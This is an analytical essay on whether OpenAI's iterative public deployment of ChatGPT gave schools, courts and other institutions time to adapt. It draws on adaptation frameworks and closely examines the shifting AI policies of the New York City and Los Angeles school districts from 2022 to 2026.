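# Whether public AI deployment gave schools, courts and institutions time to adapt

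## The claim that early release gives society time to adjust

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive artificial intelligence (AI) systems to the public so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next arrives. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, defends the practice partly by arguing that early contact with weaker systems gives people and institutions time to prepare for stronger ones. The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 tested that argument in practice. Schools, courts, publishers and employers suddenly had to decide how to respond to a technology they had not asked for.

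### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a computer program that calculates which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing. It predicts the next fragment, the training procedure compares the prediction with the real text, and a small correction to the model's internal numbers makes later predictions slightly better. Over many rounds, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of computer code. To write, it chooses a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Further training, in which people write sample answers or rate the model's own, makes it an assistant that follows instructions.

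OpenAI had offered an earlier model, GPT-3, to software developers since 2020, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the technology easier for the public to use. Anyone who opened an account could use it for free in a web browser. On launch day, the technology news site VentureBeat described an early demo that held a conversation, took follow-up questions and could admit its mistakes.

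OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to attract many users. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a journalistic account in which employees bet on the number of users in the first week; the highest guess was 100,000. The company's president reported a million within five days. Many employees, some of them in safety roles, had not realised the launch had happened. The release that prompted schools and courts to respond was therefore a minor experiment inside the company, and its staff underestimated its reach at least tenfold. By August 2026 OpenAI wrote of "a billion-plus users".

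ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, a class of systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. An essay used to be fair evidence that a student had read something and thought about it, but ChatGPT weakens that evidence because it can write passable essays.

Courts and publishers faced a different problem, hallucination, in which a model presents false content as fact. A model working on its own writes a legal citation as it writes any other sentence, by predicting what usually comes next, so it can produce a plausible name and volume number for a case that does not exist. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Because this warning was public from the first day, what happened afterwards is also a test of how much a published warning achieves.

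A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, audio or video that passes as genuine, such as a voice message that the supposed speaker never left. The first version of ChatGPT produced only text, but other generative tools could already imitate faces and voices. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asked lawmakers for protection against deceptive impersonation and "unauthorized digital replicas".

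### How OpenAI states the claim

The launch post described ChatGPT as the latest step in OpenAI's iterative deployment. OpenAI justified that approach there by what the company itself had learned, since lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, a model that writes computer code, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. The argument that early release gives society time to adjust became prominent in February 2023, when OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

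In that document, OpenAI argued that powerful AI will speed up change in the world, and that people adjust more easily to gradual change than to one shock. It also argued that people can't plan the adjustment in advance, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so they have to learn from using it. On this view, releasing weaker versions first gives people, policymakers and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". Society can survive mistakes made at that stage, which OpenAI contrasted with having only one chance to get things right.

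In the same document, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Its examples of harms were the empowerment of malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race among developers. It also expected that a transition that began slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. If that forecast is right, most of the adjustment has to happen in the early years.

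Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) supported this claim with a theory of how AI progresses. OpenAI once pictured AGI as a sudden moment when systems would jump from toy problems to changing the world. If so, today's system teaches little about tomorrow's, and it is prudent to hold back. The company now gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2 in 2019, though The Decoder reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sees that model's gradual release as an early case of the iterative approach. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". A reader who doubts that progress will be steady has no reason to accept this conclusion. OpenAI conceded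 as much when it compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, in which people in the field saw a setback or a learning opportunity depending on what they already believed.

The year before, in a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had told students that a major update every couple of years was too coarse. More capable models would have to be deployed "even more iteratively", Altman said, with everyone affected negotiating the rules along the way, though how to do this was not yet obvious. Altman did not address the fact that smaller steps make each change easier to absorb but add no time. If capability advances just as far over the same two years, an institution that revises its rules once a year only has more versions to keep track of.

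*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, is the newest full restatement of the claim. Altman writes that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of capability. He ranks iterative deployment among the most important things OpenAI has figured out, but says it is not the company's only safety strategy.

OpenAI now treats the idea as part of "resilience", meaning the organisations, systems and people that help a society anticipate, withstand and recover from AI-driven disruptions. Its example is the car, which it says became broadly beneficial because societies built seat belts and other protections around it. But the United States first required seat belts in new cars in 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. Legislators could be that slow because cars had stayed similar enough for decades of experience with them to remain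 relevant, which may not be true of AI.

### Three purposes, and the one on trial

In a single sentence of the 2025 document, OpenAI gives iterative deployment three purposes: to improve its own understanding of safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. A release can easily achieve one of these without the others. A developer can learn from a release within weeks, as users find failures and engineers correct them. Benefits spread as soon as people find the product useful. Social adjustment depends on the schedules of institutions that OpenAI does not control, such as school boards and committees that draft rules of evidence. A company could learn a great deal from a release, and a billion people could benefit from it, while judges still had no workable way to deal with a fake recording.

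How well schools, courts, publishers and employers adapted is evidence only about the claim that early release gives society time to adjust. If they adapted badly, OpenAI would have to drop that claim, but it could still defend early release by pointing to what its engineers learned or what its users gained.

Rapid spread also works against preparation, and OpenAI has a stake in rapid spread. In its August 2026 newsletter, the company described a "flywheel" in which broad access creates scale, scale brings revenue, and revenue pays for the computing power behind more capable models. This financial motive does not make the argument about society false, but it is a good reason to judge the argument by what institutions managed to do and to give little weight to the company's confidence in it. If income from one release helps pay for the next model, then release also helps set the pace that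 institutions have to match, so early release may take away some of the time it gives. Critics go further and ask whether institutions needed a public release to begin preparing at all.

### A weak form and a strong form

The claim that early release gives society "time to adapt" has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that public release makes institutions notice language models, so that officials who had regarded them as a research curiosity start to write policies, commission studies and argue about them. The strong form is that institutions have a working, enforced response to the existing capability before a much more capable system arrives. A school that blocks a chatbot in January has noticed it, but whether the school has adjusted depends on whether its marks still reflect what its students can do.

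OpenAI's wording covers both the weak and strong forms of the claim. The weak form is that people get time to understand what is happening and to experience the benefits and downsides in person. The strong form includes adapting the economy and putting regulation in place, as well as Altman's demand that society integrate each level of capability. The safety argument depends on the strong form or something close to it, because noticing a weak system does not by itself make a powerful one less dangerous. Going step by step is safer for society only if institutions do something useful between the steps and what they do still works after the next one.

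A defender could object that no institution ever finishes adjusting, to cars or to anything else. OpenAI's 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, takes this view of law and recommends that governments agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities evolve. The objection is fair, so "finishing" should not require final rules, but the rules do need to work for the systems people are already using.

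The objection also leaves room for a position between the two forms. Institutions might fail to keep up with any particular system and still get better at responding. A court that had struggled with invented cases, for example, might deal faster with invented videos. That would be a real gain from early release, and it would show up as shorter delays from one round to the next.

The strong form also depends on what counts as a large step. For an institution, a step is large when it stops an existing response from working, and a higher version number is a poor guide to that. For example, a rule written for students who paste essay questions into a chatbot stops working once software can log in to the course website and complete the assignments unaided.

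Different parts of society adjust at different speeds. In computer security, the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that large companies can spend heavily on protecting themselves, while less wealthy organisations that matter to society will find it much harder to use AI to defend themselves. A similar gap exists between a well-funded law firm and a rural county court.

### OpenAI's own doubts

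OpenAI has qualified the strong form of this claim in its own publications. *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) begins with the reassurance that daily life went on after machines passed the popular idea of the Turing test, in which a computer's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. But it also called the gap between what most people did with AI and what AI could do "immense", and three years of public access had not closed that gap. People who treat a chatbot as a better search engine have had time to adjust to that use, but may have learned little about systems that can do a researcher's work.

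The same text describes two possible futures. In one, AI behaves like earlier technologies, people have time to adapt and conventional policy works. In the other, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, develops and spreads at unprecedented speed. OpenAI granted that society might struggle to adapt to this in the "normal way" and that typical regulation could not be expected to do much. By OpenAI's own account, then, the strong form of the claim is safe only in the first future.

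By September 2026 the tone was more urgent. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described "a closing window" for establishing safeguards before AI capabilities outpace the institutions that govern them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was arguing for particular bills, and such writing is usually urgent. But he also admitted that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the gravest risks, which fits poorly with the hopes of 2023. California, New York and Illinois had passed safety laws for the most advanced models, but Congress had not yet enacted the mandatory national rules that Lehane wanted. OpenAI itself endorsed some of the California bills only after what Lehane called the recent jump in capabilities.

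In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI rated its model Astra as the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its internal risk framework. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept preparing Astra for release, with stronger safeguards. Days later, Cawley (2026) reported in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted AI development to slow down.

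OpenAI slowed some of its work that summer. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. Its stated reasons were monitoring, the models' behaviour and the security of its own research systems, not whether courts or schools had adapted. The nearest thing to a promise to wait for society is in Altman's April essay, where he foresees periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments to solve serious "societal problems" before proceeding.

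On 30 November 2026, exactly four years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, replied in a commentary of the same title that this was a fancy way of saying there were no limits. That is harsh, since OpenAI presents its proposal as a starting point, but the proposal leaves open who decides whether safeguards are sufficient and whether society's readiness counts as a safeguard.

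That omission matters more now because the stakes are higher than they were in 2022. When a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, a judge can strike it out and the client can usually recover. The damage from an automated attack on a hospital's network may be impossible to repair. Institutions could take years to learn about chatbots, but they may not have that long with a system like Astra.

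## What adapting requires and how its delay can be measured

Whether institutions had enough time to adapt depends on what adapting involves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. A school adapts when it has students write their essays in a supervised room, but a developer that trains its chatbot to refuse essay questions is changing the capability instead. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

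Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptive measures by when they interrupt a harm. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. A court facing deepfaked evidence, for instance, could punish whoever submits it, examine recordings before a jury hears them, or reopen a case decided on the basis of a fake.

### Five steps, and how each can fail

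An institution that adapts fully goes through five steps. Its people encounter the technology, it recognises a problem, it makes a rule, it gains the means to enforce the rule (such as staff, training and tools), and it revises the rule when the technology changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a shorter cycle, in which society identifies risks, chooses responses, then carries them out and measures whether they work. Contact is a separate step here because it is the only one that public release guarantees.

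An institution that encounters AI may not recognize its effects, because it notices only the changes it measures. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over the carrying while people go on packing. Employment statistics show no change, since everyone still has a job. Similarly, a school that tracked only marks could attribute higher marks from chatbot-written essays to better teaching.

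Recognition does not always lead to a rule either. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) surveyed more than 1,200 American school principals. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the University of Chicago centre that published the paper, teachers used generative AI in 6% of schools in 2022 and in 90% by 2025, yet most principals reported no written AI policy. One reason is that schools wait for higher authorities to act first. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) describes a high school in Streator, Illinois, whose leaders knew that some teachers felt lost. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, they were still waiting for the state board, and perhaps the federal government, because they did not want to write a policy and then redo it. Waiting is sensible for one school, but it adds the state's delay to the school's own.

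A published rule may also fail to reach the people who have to apply it. Langreo reports that 36 education departments, counting Puerto Rico's, had issued guidance on AI. But in a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey in February and March 2026, 82% of 2,069 teachers said they had received no formal guidance on using AI in their own work. Part of the reason is that state documents tend to be broad, and districts have to translate them into classroom practice. Training also lags, with only 64% of the schools in Campos and Singleton's survey having offered teachers any on AI by 2025. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found that half of schools had no policy at all. The 6% in the title suggests that many of the existing policies gave teachers little they could act on.

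Even a rule that staff understand and enforce can go out of date. Suppose a university trains its markers to notice one chatbot's stock phrases. If the next version writes differently, the training stops working, and it does harm if the markers still trust it.

Institutions can fail in these ways even when they understand the problem. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. They name three obstacles to carrying out a good response once it is known: the people involved may not share an understanding of it, institutions may lack money or technical skill, and some responses need several countries to cooperate. Early release may help build shared understanding, but it does not increase a school's budget.

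### Counting the delay in doublings

The adaptation delay, D, is the time from the public release of a capability to a working, enforced institutional response. Liu uses a similar measure for robots and usefully specifies that public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the delay. But Liu counts the opening of a formal review as a substantive response, while D continues until the response works and is enforced. D also starts earlier, because Liu measures institutional delay from the moment someone verifies a problem, while D includes the time an institution takes to notice it.

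A delay in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the technology is improving. Suppose a capability, measured for example by the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every T months. Over a delay of D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T). If, hypothetically, a rule takes 36 months from release to start working and the capability doubles every 6 months, the capability will have doubled six times by then and be 2⁶ = 64 times its level at release.

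The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, T. Over the same rule process, the increase would be eightfold with a T of 12 months and 4,096-fold with a T of 3 months, because each halving of T squares the factor. Halving the delay takes the square root of the factor, so cutting the rule process from 36 months to 18, with T at 6 months, reduces the factor from 64 to 8.

Thirty-six months is a realistic figure for American federal courts, because an amendment to a federal rule generally takes about three years, according to U.S. Courts' *Pending Rules and Forms Amendments*. An advisory committee usually considers the proposal and publishes it for comment in the first year. The Standing Committee and the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, review it in the second, and the Supreme Court and Congress in the third. U.S. Courts counts at least seven stages of formal comment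 and review, though the judiciary can expedite them. The three years start when someone proposes a rule, so D also includes the time before that and any training of judges afterwards.

The delay grows if an institution repeats this process, writing each rule for the systems available when drafting begins and starting the next rule as soon as the previous one takes effect. Each rule is then 36 months behind on its first day and 72 months behind on its last, or twelve doublings in the invented case. Drafters can reduce the delay by updating the text as they go, or by writing rules that do not depend on what a particular model can do.

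That possibility also shows the limits of D/T, since a 64-fold increase in capability does not make a rule 64 times worse. A supervised paper exam works against a chatbot of any strength if students cannot reach one during the exam, while a rule that relies on a chatbot's mistakes may fail after a single doubling. D/T measures how much change a response has to withstand, but whether it can do so depends on its design.

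A single value of D can also hide large differences between institutions. Campos and Singleton combined policy, training, guidance and tools into one index of how far schools had integrated AI, and schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower. Controlling for district size reduced that gap by over a third. The index measures integration at one point in time, so it can't be used to calculate each school's delay, but it suggests that small districts would take longer. A fair measure of D would therefore include when the first, typical and slowest schools had a working response.

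### Why control tends to come late

The best-known account of this problem is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people could still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One of his examples was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee its effects on air quality or social life. Those effects are now obvious, but whole economies depend on cars.

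Iterative deployment seems to answer this dilemma, since it aims to reveal harms while the technology is still easy to control. Collingridge's remedy was similar. According to Genus and Stirling, he favoured decisions that people can correct quickly and at low cost, and wanted society to keep several technical options open. But he also warned that competition narrows those options, and that capital-intensive technologies with specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct. Frontier AI has both problems. Releasing a system helps society learn about it, but also brings in users and revenue that make it harder to withdraw.

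The dilemma is less severe for a school or court than for a government trying to control the technology itself. A school cannot recall ChatGPT, but it can still bring back supervised exams in any term it chooses. If it waits, the marks it awards in the meantime lose their value.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* helps explain why some responses come faster than others. It distinguishes knowing about a risk from being able to control it. Regulators have done best where a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm. They let millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up, but they knew what exhaust gases did, and control eventually caught up. They have struggled with harms that depend on how people behave and with broad, loosely defined technologies, among which the article places AI. By this reasoning, courts should adapt fairly quickly to invented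 citations, because judges have long punished false statements, whereas schools have a harder task in deciding what students still need to learn. The article counts late control as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

Lawyers have a related idea, the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Some rules then outlast the technology they were written for, and some problems have no rule at all. The pacing problem is about relative speed, which D/T expresses as a number, while the Collingridge dilemma is about whether people learn of a technology's harms before it is entrenched. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem,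 but it would still have to act without knowing the harms or wait until the technology was entrenched.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. The buffer exists because the first model to reach a given level of performance is expensive, but later developers can match it for much less. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that.

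During the buffer, society knows what malicious users will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by strengthening the security of power grids or stockpiling protective equipment. According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner acknowledges that the buffer might still be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once.

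Toner was writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but her idea points to a tension within OpenAI's claim. When a company releases its most capable model to everyone on the first day, its new capabilities become widely available as soon as they appear, so the buffer is zero. Institutions then have to adapt while their students or litigants are already using the model. A defender of iterative deployment can answer that a weak public model acts as a forecast of the stronger one, which is Toner's second way of lengthening the buffer. This works only if people draw the right lesson from the weak model, unlike a teacher who concludes from ChatGPT's early mistakes that AI cannot write a good essay.

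In a staged release, a developer makes one system available in steps. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this approach because it gives society more time to adapt. Its weakness is that a teacher or county judge is unlikely to be in the small group that gets access first.

### What would count as evidence

The strong form of the claim is that early release gives institutions enough time to adapt. Let G be the time between the release of a weak system and the arrival of a much stronger one. The claim holds if the institutions' delay in adapting, D, is shorter than G, and if the response they built for the weak system also works against the strong one. Releasing the weak system sooner lengthens G, unless the release also speeds up work on the stronger one.

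A rule that met both conditions would be evidence in favour. Shorter delays in later rounds would also be evidence, particularly if officials could trace the improvement to experience with an earlier model. Counts of users and published policies would support only the weak form. Rules that took effect only after the systems they addressed were no longer in use would count against the strong form. Delays with causes that release cannot affect, such as a fixed committee calendar or a shortage of trained staff, would also count against it.

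The harm done during the delay also matters, because OpenAI's argument assumes that early stakes are low. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models anyone can download, treats acceptable risk as depending partly on how well prepared society is for a model. A weak model is therefore not necessarily low-stakes if society is unprepared, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested".

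Even a complete record of delays would not show whether public deployment gave institutions time to adapt, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, faced a similar problem when they tried to measure how vulnerable countries are to AI. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response, but judged that definition too hard to apply. When they tested their indicators on Australia, they also could not tell whether the country's results were good enough, because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience.

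The lack of a comparison case without early release weakens favourable evidence more than unfavourable evidence. A court system that had good rules in time might have written them anyway, after demonstrations or limited trials. But if it didn't have good rules in time, early release failed to give it enough time, whatever would have happened otherwise. Even then, early release may have helped, because institutions might have done worse if the first system they encountered had been stronger.

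## School bans, reversals and new restrictions on student AI use

The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, blocked ChatGPT within about five weeks of its release. Both soon reconsidered, but in September 2026 both introduced restrictions that go further than the original blocks. Comparing their two responses gives some idea of whether institutions handle AI better the second time.

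### The first blocks

Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 to "protect academic honesty, while a risk/benefit assessment is conducted", according to *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*, a round-up of large districts by the education news site Chalkbeat. New York City's education department confirmed its own block on 3 January 2023. In Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, a department spokesperson cited harm to student learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers. The same spokesperson told Government Technology that the department blocked ChatGPT because schools asked it to.

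Seattle and Oakland followed, while Chicago and Philadelphia left the site open. Baltimore County blocked it, but told Chalkbeat that it had not created or changed any policy. A district can block the site without deciding what students still need to learn or how teachers should mark an essay that a chatbot may have written.

New York's block was also looser than the news coverage suggested. In his May 2023 essay *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, David Banks, then chancellor of the city's schools, explained that the city had put ChatGPT on its list of restricted websites, alongside YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that any school could ask for access. He also announced a change of course. He now thought that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students who would grow up to work with it. His staff had talked to technology industry leaders and to teachers,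 some of whom already used generative AI in their work. At one middle school in Queens, students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether the answers were right.

By August 2023 the Los Angeles superintendent was looking into a more permissive policy too, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026). The district later let students aged 13 or over use approved AI tools once they had taken digital citizenship lessons and reviewed its responsible use policy.

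### Three years without a citywide rule

New York City lifted its block in less than five months. In October 2023 it announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach, as Klein reported in *180 Degree Turn* (2023), but it did not publish citywide guidance until 24 March 2026, almost 40 months after ChatGPT's release. Some schools wrote their own rules while they waited, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*.

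California and Oregon published the first state guidance on AI in schools in 2023, and by September 2026 at least 37 states had guidance, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026). But Campos and Singleton's survey of principals showed that state guidance did not reliably lead to local rules.

Students used AI without waiting for schools to set rules. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a nationally representative 2025 survey by RAND, an American research organisation, in which 54% of middle and high school students said they used AI for school. 53% of English, mathematics and science teachers used it in their teaching.

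The federal government gave districts little consistent direction. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 calling for AI throughout school education, but in May 2026 the Surgeon General's office recommended that schools limit screen time, as Klein noted in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (2026). The Department of Education said in August that limits on devices were ultimately a local decision.

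### The restrictions of 2026

New York's March guidance sorted uses of AI by risk with a "traffic light". New York City Public Schools (2026) recommended AI for brainstorming, scheduling and formatting documents, and prohibited it for grading, counselling and monitoring behaviour. Mills Rodrigo reports that almost all student use fell into the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers. The city gave the public 45 days to comment, but many parents demanded a moratorium. In June the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted the draft had "missed the mark" and put it on hold. The city then froze new purchases of educational software for nearly two months.

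The policy that replaced the draft, announced on 2 September 2026, was much stricter. For one school year, it bans generative AI tools that students use themselves, from the city's programme for two-year-olds through eighth grade (about age 14). The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high school students may try five approved products under a teacher's supervision, and every high school student takes two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need, such as eye-tracking software for students who cannot type by hand. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

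Hours later, Los Angeles officials disclosed that they had gone further, removing generative AI from district devices for all of their roughly 378,000 students. The school board, which had voted in June to limit screen time, had not known. Senior administrators had added the AI restriction on their own authority, in the spirit of that vote, as Blume reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026). Board member Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee on AI, thought the previous year's rule was still in force. Parents who had come to the committee's first meeting to demand a moratorium had to revise their speeches at the podium.

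Other places may follow. About half the candidates for Chicago's school board signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Sequeira's *The country's two largest school districts have restricted AI for students* (2026).

Estonia's government is working with OpenAI to provide a custom AI platform in upper secondary schools, according to EdSurge's *AI Won’t Replace Educators, But It Is Changing How Students Learn*. The government is not introducing AI in earlier grades because it wants children to build knowledge and skills first. Upper secondary students still write by hand when they begin learning something and use AI later for feedback. New York has a similar age cutoff, but it allows AI above that age mainly as a trial, while Estonia treats it as a normal part of school.

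### How a block works, and where it stops

Schools block AI tools with web filters, software that sorts websites and apps into categories and blocks the forbidden ones. Los Angeles uses a filter called Lightspeed. On district Chromebooks, it stops students from opening any site or app that it classes as an AI tool, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). The filter is tied to the student's account, so it also works when a student signs in to a district profile on a personal laptop.

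A student can get around the filter by signing out, or by using a family computer or a phone with its own data connection. Chalkbeat pointed out this gap when New York confirmed its first block in 2023, and it was still there in 2026. Los Angeles had no policy on what students could do on their own devices. At New York's press conference, a reporter asked what teachers could do about students who had AI write their homework. Chancellor Samuels replied that schools had been dealing with this for years, and that the city would keep supporting teachers and talking to parents (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

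This gap matters because homework is the easiest schoolwork to have a chatbot do unnoticed. A block prevents use that a teacher could supervise but not unsupervised use at home, which schools have to address in other ways, such as detection software or supervised exams. A block is more effective during the school day. New York State also bans students' phones in school, so students there have few other ways to reach a chatbot during lessons.

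Blocking has become harder since 2022, when a district could deal with ChatGPT by restricting one website. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that Google Search now summarises its results with AI by default, the design tool Canva offers AI help with pictures and layouts, and some translation and read-aloud tools for English learners depend on generative AI. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the search summaries, but students can hardly avoid reading an answer at the top of the page. Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford, told Klein that generative AI had entered so many products that it was "hard to disentangle".

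New York City officials said they would disable the AI features of 38 programs used in schools and drop any program whose AI they could not turn off. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that eight days before term, they had not published the list or explained how they would check that the AI was gone. They named the publisher HMH's reading curriculum as one example, but HMH said its elementary reading program had no student-facing AI to turn off. The maker of Amira, a digital reading tutor in 222 schools, asked the city what the policy meant for its product. Officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI the city's 1,600 schools were using.

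Enforcement is also uncertain. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the policy. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the city's teachers' union, objected that this left schools to work out "after the fact" whether the software they used was allowed.

Some supporters want a ban even though they accept that some students will get around it. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that urges caution about AI, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. That argument has some force in a district with around 900,000 students, since a company that wants the contract has a reason to offer a version without AI. It is weaker for consumer products such as ChatGPT, which students can use without the district buying anything.

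### The evidence officials had

Mamdani justified the ban partly by a lack of evidence. He said he had not seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit.

The research available to him was thin. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 review from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, identified only 20 strong causal studies among more than 800 papers. A causal study can separate the effect of AI from other differences between students, for example by giving a tool to some classes at random and comparing them with the rest. Results were mixed for students who used AI and more promising for teachers. None of the studies of student use took place in American schools, so neither supporters nor opponents of a ban had strong evidence from classrooms like New York's.

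The research grew quickly, but not in time for September. Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 1,686 papers in the AI Hub for Education's collection at the end of June 2026, about twice as many as before. In the November edition of the Hub's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the number of causal studies had risen to 52, roughly 3% of the total. Five of the new studies examined student use in American schools. Education Week, reporting on the update, said students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

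Students often produce better work with AI, but the gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, once they lose access to it, according to a 2026 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cited in *AI is in nearly every classroom*. This may explain why homework and test scores can give different impressions. A school that judged an AI tool by the work students produced with it could conclude that they were learning more when they were learning less.

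If the effect depends on how a tool works and how students use it, a blanket ban is crude. New York's high school trials fit the evidence better, because they use products that the city chose partly for keeping "students as the primary thinker". For younger children, the city had strong evidence of neither benefit nor harm, so Mamdani put the burden of proof on the product. That is a reasonable standard for something a school chooses to buy, though the city had not applied it before. Its approval process checks tools for data privacy and security, but New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists instructional effectiveness among the things the process does not yet cover.

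OpenAI said early release was meant to let people learn from using AI, but by September 2025 almost three years of mass use had produced only the 20 causal studies on schools in the March review. Controlled studies lag behind use, which spreads by itself, because they need willing schools, funding and at least some months of teaching.

### Learning from experience, or starting again

New York arguably learned something between 2023 and 2026. The 2023 block was an all-or-nothing decision about a website, while the 2026 policy sets different rules by age and distinguishes supervised writing tools from open chatbots. The newer policy also covers AI that the city itself had bought, has a fixed end date, and came after officials withdrew an unpopular draft.

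Much of that learning came from other technologies, however. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former mathematics teacher, said that legislators had more than a decade of evidence on smartphones and social media before New York banned phones in schools. He said he was glad not to wait a decade again. He also recalled Photomath, an app that could solve mathematics problems from a photograph several years before ChatGPT, and said the education department had given teachers no guidance on it. On this account, officials acted because they regretted being slow about phones, and they could have acted for that reason without an early release of ChatGPT.

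Parents' experience with AI contributed to the new policy. Council Member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were talking to AI programs to learn to read. These parents were reacting to products already in their children's classrooms, and a private demonstration of a chatbot would probably not have moved them in the same way. But schools had adopted most of the software the parents objected to while the city had no comprehensive policy, so the city's delay had created part of the problem the new policy was meant to solve.

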